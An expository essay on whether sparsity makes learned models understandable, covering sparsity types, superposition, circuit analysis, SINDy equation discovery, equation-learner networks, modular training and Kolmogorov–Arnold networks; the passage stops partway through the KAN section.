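# Does sparsity make the structure of a learned model understandable?

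## What kinds of sparsity are there, and what would it mean to understand a model's structure?

A model is sparse when most of its possible parts go unused. Statisticians and engineers have long preferred sparse models because a short description of data is easier to check and explain than a long one. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks that use very few of their possible connections, hoping that people can work out how the networks get from input to output. Whether this hope is reasonable depends on which parts are sparse and what counts as understanding the network.

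### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In symbols, a layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b a list of constants and σ the nonlinear function. Each sum, together with its nonlinear step, is called a neuron or unit, and its output is its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. In a dense model nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each unit depends on nearly everything in the layer before.

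The nonlinear steps let later layers build new quantities out of earlier ones. Without them, a stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. A feature is a quantity that a network computes internally and uses in later steps, and composition is building features out of other features.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token's position. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers, which are weighted sums with a nonlinear step, transform the information at one position. Both kinds of layer add their output to the stream rather than overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes the stream at any depth as the input plus everything the layers so far have added. This makes it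 possible to ask what a single layer contributed.

### Four places to be sparse

The oldest kind of sparsity is sparse selection from a dictionary, which is a list of building blocks. A model or signal is a weighted sum of these blocks, and most of the weights are zero. SINDy, a method for finding equations of motion from data, selects from a list of simple functions that the user fixes in advance.

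A dictionary can also be learned through training. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) compares SINDy's list with a dictionary learned from the neurons of GraphCast, a network that forecasts weather. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary in which GraphCast's activations become sparse. This is activation sparsity, which means that few features are active on any one input, though different ones may be active on the next.

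Weight sparsity means that most of a model's connections are exactly zero, whatever the input. This differs from the sparsity of mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of their blocks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) classes those models as dense because almost all their weights are nonzero.

The fourth kind is used in parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into a sum of simple components. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the components should add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for the output on any particular input. The weights themselves can all be nonzero.

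A toy network with four inputs shows that none of these brings the others with it. Four hidden units each add up the inputs with weights of +1 or −1, then square the result:

- h₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)²
- h₂ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)²
- h₃ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)²
- h₄ = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)²

The output y is a weighted sum of the four units, and sixteen connections link the four inputs to these units. The dictionary consists of the ten possible quadratic terms: four squares such as x₁² and six products such as x₁x₂. Each input has one weight component, which consists of the four weights on its connections to the units.

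In the first case, the output weights are ⅛, ⅛, −⅛ and −⅛. When the output is multiplied out, nearly all the terms cancel, leaving y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. This function uses only two of the ten dictionary terms, even though every connection in the network is nonzero and every unit is active on ordinary inputs.

If the output weights are changed to 1, 2, 4 and 8, the formula for y needs all ten terms. But if the network only ever receives inputs whose signs match one of its units, such as (1, 1, −1, −1), that unit responds and the other three sums are zero, so the activations are sparse. All four components still matter, because all four inputs are nonzero. If the network instead receives one nonzero input at a time, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), every unit responds equally and only one component matters.

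Cutting nine of the sixteen connections makes the weights sparse. It leaves h₁ unchanged and reduces the other units to x₂², x₃² and x₄². The formula still has ten terms, and ordinary inputs still switch on every unit.

| Version of the toy network | Terms in the formula (of 10) | Units active on one input (of 4) | Nonzero connections (of 16) | Components needed on one input (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
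| Output weights ±⅛, ordinary inputs | **2** | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Output weights 1, 2, 4, 8, inputs matching one unit's signs | 10 | **1** | 16 | 4 |
| Output weights 1, 2, 4, 8, nine connections cut, ordinary inputs | 10 | 4 | **7** | 4 |
| Output weights 1, 2, 4, 8, one nonzero input at a time | 10 | 4 | 16 | **1** |

Component sparsity depends on how we choose to split the weights, much as sparse selection depends on the dictionary. If the components counted here had followed the hidden units instead of the inputs, the second row would have needed one component instead of four. Counting the zero weights in a network requires no such choice.

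### Counting the zeros

The direct measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero entries in a list. The list (3, 0, 0, −1) has an L0 of 2. L0 is hard to minimise. Finding the sparsest combination of dictionary entries that fits a signal is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. Ordinary network training does not help either, because it makes small changes to each number in whichever direction improves the score, and a small change to a nonzero number leaves L0 the same. In mathematical terms, as Barez and colleagues write, the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere.

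The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute values, which is 4 for the same list. L1 falls steadily as a number approaches zero, so training can reduce it gradually. But it also falls when numbers shrink without reaching zero, so training with it tends to underestimate how active the remaining features are. A sparse autoencoder can lower its L1 without becoming sparser by halving every activation and doubling the length of every dictionary entry, so designers usually fix those lengths at one. Some newer methods keep the few largest activations and set the rest to zero instead of using L1.

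### Why dense networks might be hard to read

Some neurons represent a single thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be the exception in large language models. Its proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

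*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The ReLU of h gives back f₁, and the ReLU of −h gives back f₂. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both appear to be off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the scheme recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. A purely linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. The packing therefore depends on rare features and a nonlinear step to reduce the interference, both of which networks plausibly have.

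Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such schemes in training. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They conjecture that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If that is right, a dense network is hard to understand because it compresses a larger, tidier network into fewer neurons. One could then try to recover the larger network after training, or train under constraints that discourage the compression.

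The conjecture remains under dispute. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are the main thing superposition was meant to explain, but they are weak evidence for it because they can arise without it. Shi and colleagues show this by starting with two features that have one neuron each and rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap and there are no more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons also appear in models that have more neurons than they need. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition in language models as a hypothesis.

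### Circuits and how people test them

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how the network computes one from another. To explain that, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's units (nodes) and connections (edges) that are each supposed to carry out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Researchers differ greatly in what they count as a node or an edge. Some count a whole attention layer as one node. For Gao and colleagues, a node is as small as a single neuron and an edge is a single nonzero weight, so a "small circuit" in one paper may not be comparable with one in another.

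Pruning means removing units or connections. Engineers prune a model so that it takes less compute to run, while interpretability researchers prune to isolate a circuit, deleting the parts that a behaviour doesn't need. The basic tool is ablation, which means switching a part off to see what changes. A unit can be switched off by setting it to zero or to its average value. If a unit hovers around 5 on every input, setting it to zero disturbs everything downstream, even if the unit carries no information. Setting it to its average removes only its variation across inputs. The two methods can therefore give different results for which parts matter.

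Ablation can test whether a circuit is necessary, meaning the behaviour suffers when the circuit is switched off, and whether it is sufficient, meaning the behaviour survives when the rest of the network is switched off. Passing both tests is hard, partly because networks often have backup routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour they are meant to account for.

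Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the full model does and how it does it. Many authors use the word more narrowly. Some call a circuit faithful if it is necessary and sufficient. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls weight components faithful if they add up to the original weights, which the toy network's components do by construction. A circuit or a set of components can meet these narrower standards even when the explanation people give of it is wrong.

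### Three checks

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) offers one that does not include sparsity. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard, under which understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They divide the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions.

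Structural interpretability, in the sense used from here on, is narrower. It means being able to read from a model's parts and connections what it computes from what, on all inputs and not only on chosen examples. In practice that comes to three checks:

1. Can people describe what each part does?
2. Can they trace where its inputs come from and where its output goes?
3. Does the description hold on inputs that nobody used in making it?

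The toy network shows that one of these can hold without the others. In its first version, the formula x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ describes the function, since it predicts every output, but it leaves out the structure, because no unit multiplies x₁ by x₂. In the second version, h₂ acts as a detector for the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) on the inputs that suggested that label. But all four units respond equally to (1, 0, 0, 0), so the label fails the third check.

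The version with nine connections cut does better. Its second unit depends only on x₂ for every possible input, because its connections to the other inputs have been removed. This is the basic argument for weight sparsity, and it bears most directly on the second check. It is a good argument, but a limited one. Weight sparsity does not guarantee that a person can interpret the values passed along the remaining connections, and if there are millions of them, tracing may be possible in principle but impractical.

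*AC-SINDy* (Racioppo, 2026) lets a small network build and combine its own features, rather than select terms from a fixed list, and imposes sparsity on both steps. The questions are whether networks that are sparse in this way pass the three checks, what people learn from them that they would not have learned from a short formula, and whether an answer that holds for a handful of physical variables still holds for a language model.

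## What does sparse selection from a fixed list of functions give us?

With a fixed list of candidate functions, sparse selection is a regression problem:

y = Θ(x)ξ

Here y is the quantity to explain, Θ(x) is a table with one column per candidate function and one row per observation, and ξ is the list of coefficients, most of which should be zero.

The candidate functions can be nonlinear, but the coefficients only multiply them. This makes fitting easy because the squared error has a single lowest point, which a computer can find directly, as long as no candidate is a weighted sum of the others. But fitting can't change the functions themselves. If the list contains sin(x) and sin(2x), the method can select from them, but it can't adjust the frequency to get sin(1.7x).

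### How SINDy finds an equation

SINDy stands for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, designed it for systems that change over time according to some rule dx/dt = f(x), and assumed that f has only a few terms. The method has six steps:

1. Record the variables at many moments.
2. Measure or estimate how fast each variable is changing at those moments. These rates play the part of y, with a separate regression for each variable.
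3. Choose the candidate functions and calculate their values at every recorded moment, which fills in Θ.
4. Find the coefficients that minimise the squared error. At this stage nearly all of them are nonzero.
5. Set every coefficient smaller than a cutoff λ to zero.
6. Refit the coefficients that are left, then repeat steps 5 and 6 until the selection stops changing.

The first fit tends to spread one term's effect over several similar candidates, and the refitting corrects for this. It also avoids the shrinkage that L1 penalties cause. In *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization and automated model discovery*, McCulloch, St. Pierre and colleagues (2023) ran several thousand fits of models for how materials deform. They found that L1 strongly biased the results, while L0 gave better control over the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. They also warn that any of these methods can drop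 a term that matters if the user makes the model too sparse.

In SINDy, the cutoff λ controls how many terms the equation keeps. Brunton and colleagues suggest testing several values on held-back data and looking for the point where extra terms stop improving accuracy much. The effect of a given cutoff depends on the units. If we measure x in millimetres instead of metres, the coefficient of x² in the equation for dx/dt falls by a factor of 1,000, while the coefficient of x stays the same. This change alone can push a real term below the cutoff and remove it, unless the user first rescales the columns of the matrix of candidate functions.

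### The Lorenz system

The standard test case is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

- dx/dt = σ(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − βz

With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the system is chaotic, so two trajectories that start almost together soon move apart. Brunton and colleagues simulated it for 100 time units in steps of 0.001 and gave SINDy every monomial in x, y and z up to degree five, from the constant 1 to terms like x²z³. Each of the three equations therefore has 56 candidate terms, for a total of 168 coefficients. Trying every subset of the 56 terms would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ fits per equation.

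SINDy set 161 coefficients to zero and kept the right seven, within 0.03% of their true values. Rounded to two decimals, it found:

- dx/dt = −10.00x + 10.00y
- dy/dt = 28.00x − 1.00y − 1.00xz
- dz/dt = 1.00xy − 2.67z

A reader can learn a good deal from these seven terms. The variable z has no direct effect on how x changes. The only nonlinear terms are the products xz and xy, and without them the system could not be chaotic. Setting all three rates to zero gives three steady states, one at the origin and two where z = 27 and x and y are both 8.49 or both −8.49. If we flip the signs of x and y, the equations stay the same, so every trajectory has a mirror image. We can also ask what would happen under conditions that nobody recorded. For example, if ρ fell below 1, the two steady states away from the origin would disappear.

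All of this is possible because every term was readable before the fitting began. Somebody put xz on the list knowing what it meant, and fitting only determined whether it belonged in the equation and with what coefficient. As long as the variables themselves mean something, people can describe each part and trace each rate back to the variables that affect it, so SINDy passes the first two of the three checks almost by construction. Whether people then understand the system is a separate question. The third check, whether the description holds on new inputs, depends on whether SINDy picked the right terms.

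### When is the sparsest answer the right one?

If two different short formulas fit the same data, sparsity can't tell us which is correct. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review conditions that rule this out. The simplest uses the mutual coherence μ, which is the largest correlation, ignoring sign, between any two columns of Θ:

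μ = max |aⱼ · aₖ| / (‖aⱼ‖ ‖aₖ‖), over all pairs of different columns aⱼ and aₖ

The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. It is 0 when all the columns are at right angles and 1 when two of them are proportional. If an exact solution has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 terms, it is the unique sparsest solution. Two standard methods, greedy search (which adds one candidate at a time) and L1 minimisation, are also guaranteed to find it. At μ = 0.1 the bound is 5.5, so the guarantee covers formulas of up to five terms.

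A sufficiently sparse formula is unique because columns that are nearly at right angles can't cancel in small groups. It takes at least 1 + 1/μ of them. If two different formulas, with k and k′ terms, both fit the data exactly, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most k + k′ columns that cancels to zero. So k + k′ must be at least 1 + 1/μ, and if k is less than half of that number, k′ must be more than half.

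The functions that people put on their lists are often far from orthogonal. For example, x and x³, sampled evenly between −1 and 1, have a correlation of about 0.92. This gives a bound of about 1.05, so the guarantee covers only formulas with one term and does not apply even to a formula as simple as x − x³.

However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and recovery often succeeds even when the condition is far from met. With exact data at more than a few points, only one combination of x and x³ fits x − x³. The Lorenz example is also outside the guarantee, because z stays positive, so z⁴ and z⁵ rise and fall together and μ is close to 1. SINDy still found the correct two or three terms in each equation.

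Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, calls coherence "a blunt instrument" because it reflects only the most similar pair of candidates. Tropp's sharper measure, cumulative coherence, adds up a candidate's correlations with several others. In one example, each candidate is a decaying signal that starts one step later than the last. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.2, signals two steps apart have a correlation of 0.04, and signals three steps apart 0.008. The bound based on coherence then covers only two terms, while the bound based on cumulative coherence covers any number.

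Another reason not to rely on these theorems here is that they concern problems with more candidates than observations, where infinitely many formulas fit exactly. SINDy normally has far more observations than candidates. The Lorenz test had about 100,000 observations for 56 candidates. With perfect data, ordinary least squares would nearly always find the right coefficients without sparsity.

Similar candidates hurt SINDy mainly by amplifying noise. When x and x³ are both on the list, random errors in y cause errors in the coefficients 2.5 times as large as they would be if the two columns were at right angles. Adding x⁵ raises the factor for x³ to about 11. A cutoff then has little chance of separating real terms from spurious ones. (All of this assumes that the list is known. Uniqueness is a harder question when the dictionary is learned too.)

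### Where fixed lists fail

The most obvious failure occurs when the list lacks the function we need. A pendulum obeys d²z/dt² = −sin z. If the list has only polynomials, SINDy might return something close to −z + z³/6, which is short, readable and within 1% of the true acceleration for angles up to one radian. At half a turn the true acceleration is zero but the polynomial gives about 2, and a reader can't tell from the formula alone that it is wrong there.

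*Ensemble-SINDy*, which combines many fits, recommends starting with low-order polynomials and extending the list until the models are both sparse and accurate, because there is no guarantee that the true dynamics lie within it. Fractions such as x/(1 + x) need a different method, because no finite polynomial equals them. Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020) developed one in *SINDy-PI* after finding that earlier extensions were extremely sensitive to noise.

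Extending the list makes the number of polynomial terms grow combinatorially. Up to degree five, there are 56 terms with three variables, 3,003 with ten, and about 97 million with a hundred. Long lists also contain more near-duplicates. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics with library optimization mechanism* (2025) states that too large a library makes the regression ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the data cause large errors in the coefficients, and discovery fails. Brunton and colleagues had a related problem with a simple linear system in three variables. SINDy identified it from polynomials up to degree two or three, but adding degrees four and five allowed other combinations of terms to imitate the right answer.

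Noise does harm mainly by distorting the estimated rates of change. If two measurements taken 0.001 time units apart may each be off by 0.01, their difference can be off by 0.02, and the rate estimated from them by 20. The Lorenz test avoided this because Brunton and colleagues added noise directly to the rates and left the measurements of x, y and z clean. In another test, on a standard model of how oscillations begin, they added noise to the measurements and smoothed the estimated rates. SINDy still selected the right terms, but the cubic coefficients were off by almost 8%.

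SINDy can select the wrong terms even from clean data if the data cover too few situations. Brunton and colleagues applied it to a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, which they had reduced to three variables, x, y and z. The equations of fluid flow have quadratic nonlinearities, yet the onset of regular swirls behind the cylinder seems to involve cubic ones, and specialists took about 15 years to reconcile the two. SINDy found quadratic terms when the data included the flow's approach to its regular pattern, but wrongly found cubic terms when the data came only from the settled flow. In the standard model of this flow, z is very nearly x² + y² once the flow settles, so xz and x(x² + y²) take nearly the same values at every observation, and more data from the settled flow would not help to tell them apart.

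*The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) studies this effect by changing only the external forcing on a system, so that the equations keep their form while the trajectories visit different states. Whether an equation could be recovered depended on those states and how they interacted with the noise and the algorithm. The study also provides a quick way to check whether a dataset can distinguish the candidate functions at all, without knowing the true equation. I think anyone using SINDy on a new system would want to run a check like this first.

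*MDBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that discover equations from data, found that most methods recovered valid ordinary differential equations when there was no noise, but their tolerance of noise varied considerably. Methods based on genetic programming, which evolve formulas from small pieces instead of choosing from a list, generally predicted rates of change better when the signal had at least 1,000 times the power of the noise. With noisy data, SINDy and its ensemble version produced simpler equations than the rest, but *MDBench* notes that simpler equations may have lost terms that matter.

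Results also depend heavily on how the user sets the method up. *FoundPDE* (2026) compares a new generative model with SINDy on 80 simulated trajectories from four equations in which a substance spreads and reacts. With a cutoff rule from a standard software example and a fairly large library of candidate terms, SINDy recovered the right terms in only 17 of the 80, even though the data were clean. For one of the four equations it selected no terms. The comparison therefore used a smaller library of seven terms and chose among 42 cutoffs by a statistical criterion, which is fairer to SINDy. Even so, the new model kept recovering equations at noise levels where the sparse-regression methods failed. The 17 out of 80 shows that a sensible-looking default can fail badly, but I would not take it as SINDy's typical success rate, because the test comes from a paper proposing a rival method.

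### Learning the variables but not the functions

A short equation may exist only in variables that nobody measured. In a video of a pendulum, a single angle determines the brightness of all the pixels in each frame. That angle follows a one-term equation, which is much simpler than any equation for the brightness of the pixels.

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, tackle this by joining SINDy to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One half, the encoder, turns the measurements x into a few coordinates z. The other half, the decoder, turns z back into x. SINDy fits dz/dt = Θ(z)ξ, again from a list that the user has fixed. Training adjusts the network and the coefficients together to reduce a weighted sum of four quantities:

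- the error in reconstructing x
- the error in predicting how fast z changes
- the error in predicting how fast x changes, after translating the prediction back through the decoder
- the L1 size of the coefficients

The prediction errors and the L1 penalty push the autoencoder toward coordinates with short equations, which training on reconstruction alone would not do. Every 500 passes through the data, the procedure permanently removes coefficients below 0.1. A final stage drops the L1 penalty, which shrinks coefficients, so that the remaining ones can return to their proper size.

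To test the method, Champion and colleagues hid the Lorenz system inside 128 measurements, each a mixture of x, y, z and their cubes. They ran the training ten times from different random starting weights. Two runs gave equations with seven terms, two gave ten, one gave eleven and five gave fifteen or more. The better of the seven-term models was:

- dz₁/dt = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂
- dz₂/dt = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃
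- dz₃/dt = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂

This system looks different from the Lorenz system, but rescaling its three coordinates and shifting one gives it the same form, with 27.7 in place of 28. On the pendulum video, five of ten runs found the correct equation.

These results are impressive, but someone who didn't already know the answer would have had a harder time choosing the right model. All ten Lorenz models left less than 1% of the variance unexplained. The ten-term models fitted slightly better than the seven-term ones, but Champion and colleagues highlighted a seven-term model because they preferred fewer terms. The method also needs almost noise-free data. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) describes a network with built-in denoising, intended to remove this limitation.

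The larger drawback is that part of the model is no longer readable. In ordinary SINDy the user knows what x, y and z are, but here z₁ is whatever the encoder computes. In the Lorenz test the encoder is a dense network with more than 10,000 weights, while the equation has seven coefficients. A reader can trace how z₁ affects z₂, but not how the 128 measurements produce z₁. Champion and colleagues acknowledge that this learned mapping may fail on data far from the training set, even if the equation still holds. And although the network learns its own variables, the equation can still combine them only through functions on the user's list.

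## What is gained when a small network learns its own features and how to combine them?

A network can do more than supply variables for SINDy. It can build one quantity, build the next from it, and so on, while a penalty keeps the number of steps small. The distance between two points makes a good example. If the points are (x₁, x₃) and (x₂, x₄), their distance is

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

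### One distance, written flat and in steps

No combination of the 70 monomials in four variables up to degree four equals the distance y. Where x₃ = x₄, y is |x₁ − x₂|, which has a sharp corner at zero, and polynomials are smooth. If the coordinates range from −1 to 1, any combination of the 70 differs from y by at least 0.13 somewhere.

Someone who thought of squaring y first would need only six monomials: the four squares, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. But knowing to square y is a large part of the discovery. A composed model can include that step itself:

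- d₁ = x₁ − x₂
- d₂ = x₃ − x₄
- I = d₁² + d₂²
- y = √I

Nobody measured the intermediate quantity I, but later steps can reuse it. If we also wanted to predict I², the composed model would need one more step. If we multiply I² out, it takes 19 of the 70 monomials, and a reader would have to notice that they factor. The order of the steps also shows that adding the same number to x₁ and x₂ can't change y, because they only enter through their difference. We can see this from the connections without doing any algebra.

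Composition makes fitting harder because the weights are inside other functions. The error can then have many low points instead of one, and the starting point can affect which one training reaches. McCulloch and colleagues warn that methods like SINDy, which converge well when there is a single lowest point, are not guaranteed to do so here.

A network can also learn features without building them sparsely. In *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, Wu (2025) trained an image network that computes 512 features, keeps the four most active for each galaxy and takes their weighted sum. Two features were enough to predict a galaxy's metallicity (its content of heavier elements) to within 0.087 dex, a logarithmic unit, compared with 0.085 for a typical image network. One responds to red, face-on galaxies with bright cores and the other to blue discs seen edge-on.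 The network selects sparsely from its learned features, but the layers that compute them from pixels are dense, so people can describe the features but can't easily trace how the network builds them.

### Networks made of algebraic parts

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, built a network whose units are pieces of formulas. Each layer forms weighted sums and passes them to units that compute a sine, a cosine, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) or a product of two numbers, or that pass a number on unchanged. They called it an equation learner. The user still chooses the functions in advance, but training can adjust what goes into them, so the network can learn sin(1.7x) from a plain sine unit. It minimises

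L = (1/N) Σ ‖ψ(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² + λ Σ |W|₁

where ψ(xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, N is the number of examples and |W|₁ is the L1 size of a layer's weights. For the first quarter of training λ is zero, because an early L1 penalty can trap weights at zero before they reach useful values. Then the penalty comes on and many weights shrink. For the last twentieth, the procedure holds every weight smaller than 0.001 at zero and removes the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage in the rest.

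Martius and Lampert's network recovered the pendulum equation, which a list of polynomials can only approximate. They trained it on angles and speeds between −2 and 2, with noise of 0.01, and tested it on values up to 4 in either direction. Its average error on the test was 0.016, compared with 0.364 for an ordinary network, although both had fitted the training range well.

The first version of the network had no division units. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) added units that return a/b when b is above a threshold θ and zero otherwise. Training gradually lowered θ and included a penalty, max(θ − b, 0), to keep denominators positive. The network recovered sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1) in all ten runs. It also learned the motion of a pendulum on a cart from two 20-second recordings of random movement, one for training and one for choosing the model.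 In most trials, a controller using the learned equations swung the pendulum up and balanced it, a position far outside the recorded data.

Neither version can represent the distance formula exactly, because neither has a square-root unit. Martius and Lampert left out roots and logarithms because they are undefined for negative inputs. Composition lets a short list of functions express many more formulas, but a formula may still need a function that isn't on the list.

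### Putting a price on each part

A penalty can also favour simple values over complicated ones. Desai and Strachan (2020), in *Parsimonious neural networks learn interpretable physical laws*, used an evolutionary search to minimise

F = f₁(E) + p(Σ wᵢ² + Σ f₂(wⱼ))

Here f₁(E) is a logarithmic measure of the prediction error and p sets the importance of simplicity. The first sum runs over the units, with scores wᵢ of 0 for a linear unit and 1, 2 or 3 for three nonlinear kinds. The second runs over the weights, with scores of 0 for a weight of zero, 1 for a fixed simple value such as ½ or the time step Δt, and 2 for a weight that training can adjust. Even for their small network, trying every combination would have meant training about 10²¹ networks.

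They gave the search the position x and velocity v of a simulated particle and asked for both one time step later. The best network reduced to two equations, in which m is the particle's mass and F now stands for the force:

- x(t + Δt) = x + 1.0001 vΔt + 0.9997 · ½F(x + vΔt/2) Δt²/m
- v(t + Δt) = v + 0.9997 F(x + vΔt/2) Δt/m

Apart from an error of about 3 in 10,000 in the mass, this is position Verlet, a standard algorithm for simulating Newton's laws. It estimates where the particle will be halfway through the step, calculates the force at that point, and uses that force to update both position and velocity. The network learned to compute this midpoint as an intermediate quantity.

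Desai and Strachan ran the network forward for 1,000 steps, reversed the velocity and ran it for 1,000 more. The particle closely retraced its path, and its energy stayed nearly constant. A dense network containing the same information about the force did badly on both tests. Some more complex models in the search predicted single steps more accurately than the Verlet-like one, but they conserved energy less well and were not reversible. The search selected networks by their error on the test set, so low test error is weak evidence. Reversibility and energy conservation are better evidence because the search did not select for them.

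The network discovered only part of these equations. Desai and Strachan first trained a separate small network to predict the force from the position, then froze it and placed it inside the larger one. A reader can see where the force enters the calculation, but an ordinary network computes the force itself.

In a second test, on the melting points of 218 materials, changing p gave a family of laws. The simplest nontrivial law made the melting point proportional to the Debye temperature, which reflects how stiffly the atoms vibrate. The next added a term for resistance to shearing. The most accurate law used resistance to compression instead. Desai and Strachan could read every term in it but had no explanation for the change from shearing to compression.

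### Making long connections expensive

The methods so far use units that already look like algebra. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, used ordinary units and tried to make the wiring readable. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position on a plane and penalises long connections:

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y*|b|)

ℓ_pred is the prediction error, d the length of a connection, w its weight, b a unit's constant term and y* the spacing between layers. The length is A times the sideways distance between two neurons, plus y*. With A = 0 every connection has the same length, and the penalty becomes ordinary L1.

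An L1 penalty doesn't depend on how neurons are arranged within a layer, so a network with two independent parts can still look like a tangle. The length penalty encourages neurons that work together to sit close together. Small changes to the weights can't easily move a whole neuron across a layer, so the procedure also swaps neurons. Every 200 steps in the formula experiments, it takes each of the most strongly connected neurons and swaps it with whichever neuron in the same layer shortens the connections most, if any swap shortens them. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so the network computes the same function as before. Part of the gain is therefore a better drawing of the same network, though in a small test the length penalty also allowed more weights to be removed for a given loss of accuracy than L1 alone.

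Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained such a network on the distance formula. In one of the later layers only one neuron remained active, and its activation closely followed I. The output was close to a square root of that activation. The network had not been given I or any unit for squares or roots. Its squared error was 0.0013, about ten times that of a network trained without the penalty, but the typical error was still only about 0.04 on distances of up to 2.8.

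The units compute σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the network has to build squares out of them. In another task, where three outputs all needed x₁² and two of them x₂², the network computed each square once and shared it. It wrote the square as a sum of activation functions nested inside another:

x² ≈ 0.35σ(1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05))

Few people would recognise this algebra as a square. They could still see from the wiring that a group of neurons depends on a single input and supplies several outputs, then plot the group's output to see what it computes.

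The approximation to x² is accurate to within about 0.03 for inputs between −1 and 1, where the network was trained, but at x = 2 it gives 2.5 instead of 4, and farther out it grows in a straight line. The network passes the first two checks well for its size, but whether it passes the third depends on how we describe the part, because "squares its input" is true only for inputs like those in training, while "computes this nested expression" is true for all inputs.

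The connections that seem absent from these drawings have small nonzero weights. Liu, Gan and Tegmark drew every weight and explain that the faintest lines are too thin to see. This is a weaker form of sparsity than setting the missing connections to exactly zero.

### Learning the functions on the connections

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, have a learned curve on each connection and nodes that only add. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases this design on a theorem by Vladimir Arnold and Andrey Kolmogorov that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and functions of one variable. The theorem needs only two layers, but its one-variable functions may be too jagged to learn. KANs therefore allow more layers, so that smooth functions might be enough.

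A KAN could express the distance formula with layers of four, two, one and one nodes. The first connections carry x₁, −x₂, x₃ and −x₄, so the two nodes in the next layer hold d₁ and d₂. Two connections then square them, the next node adds the squares to get I, and the last connection takes the square root. Each connection holds a spline, a curve made of short polynomial pieces, plus a multiple of σ. The square root doesn't have to be listed in advance, because a spline can approximate it. Since nodes only add, a KAN has to compute xy indirectly, as ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). According to *SW-KAN* (2026), a later version, KAN 2.0, added nodes that multiply.

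To make the network sparse, Liu, Wang and colleagues minimise

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(μ₁ Σ |Φ|₁ + μ₂ Σ S(Φ))

where both sums run over the layers and |Φ|₁ adds up the average size of each edge's output in a layer. The second term is an entropy, S = −Σ q log q, where q is one edge's share of that total. It is low when a few edges carry nearly everything. They found L1 insufficient on its own. L1 makes the total smaller, while the entropy term rewards concentrating it. After training, they remove every node whose largest incoming or outgoing edge falls below 0.01.

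The user can then replace curves with named functions. For each edge, the software takes a candidate function f, such as sine, and fits four constants so that cf(ax + b) + d matches the curve. In a demonstration on exp(sin(πx) + y²), the network shrank from five hidden nodes to one, and the final formula was 1.0 exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which is correct to the digits shown.

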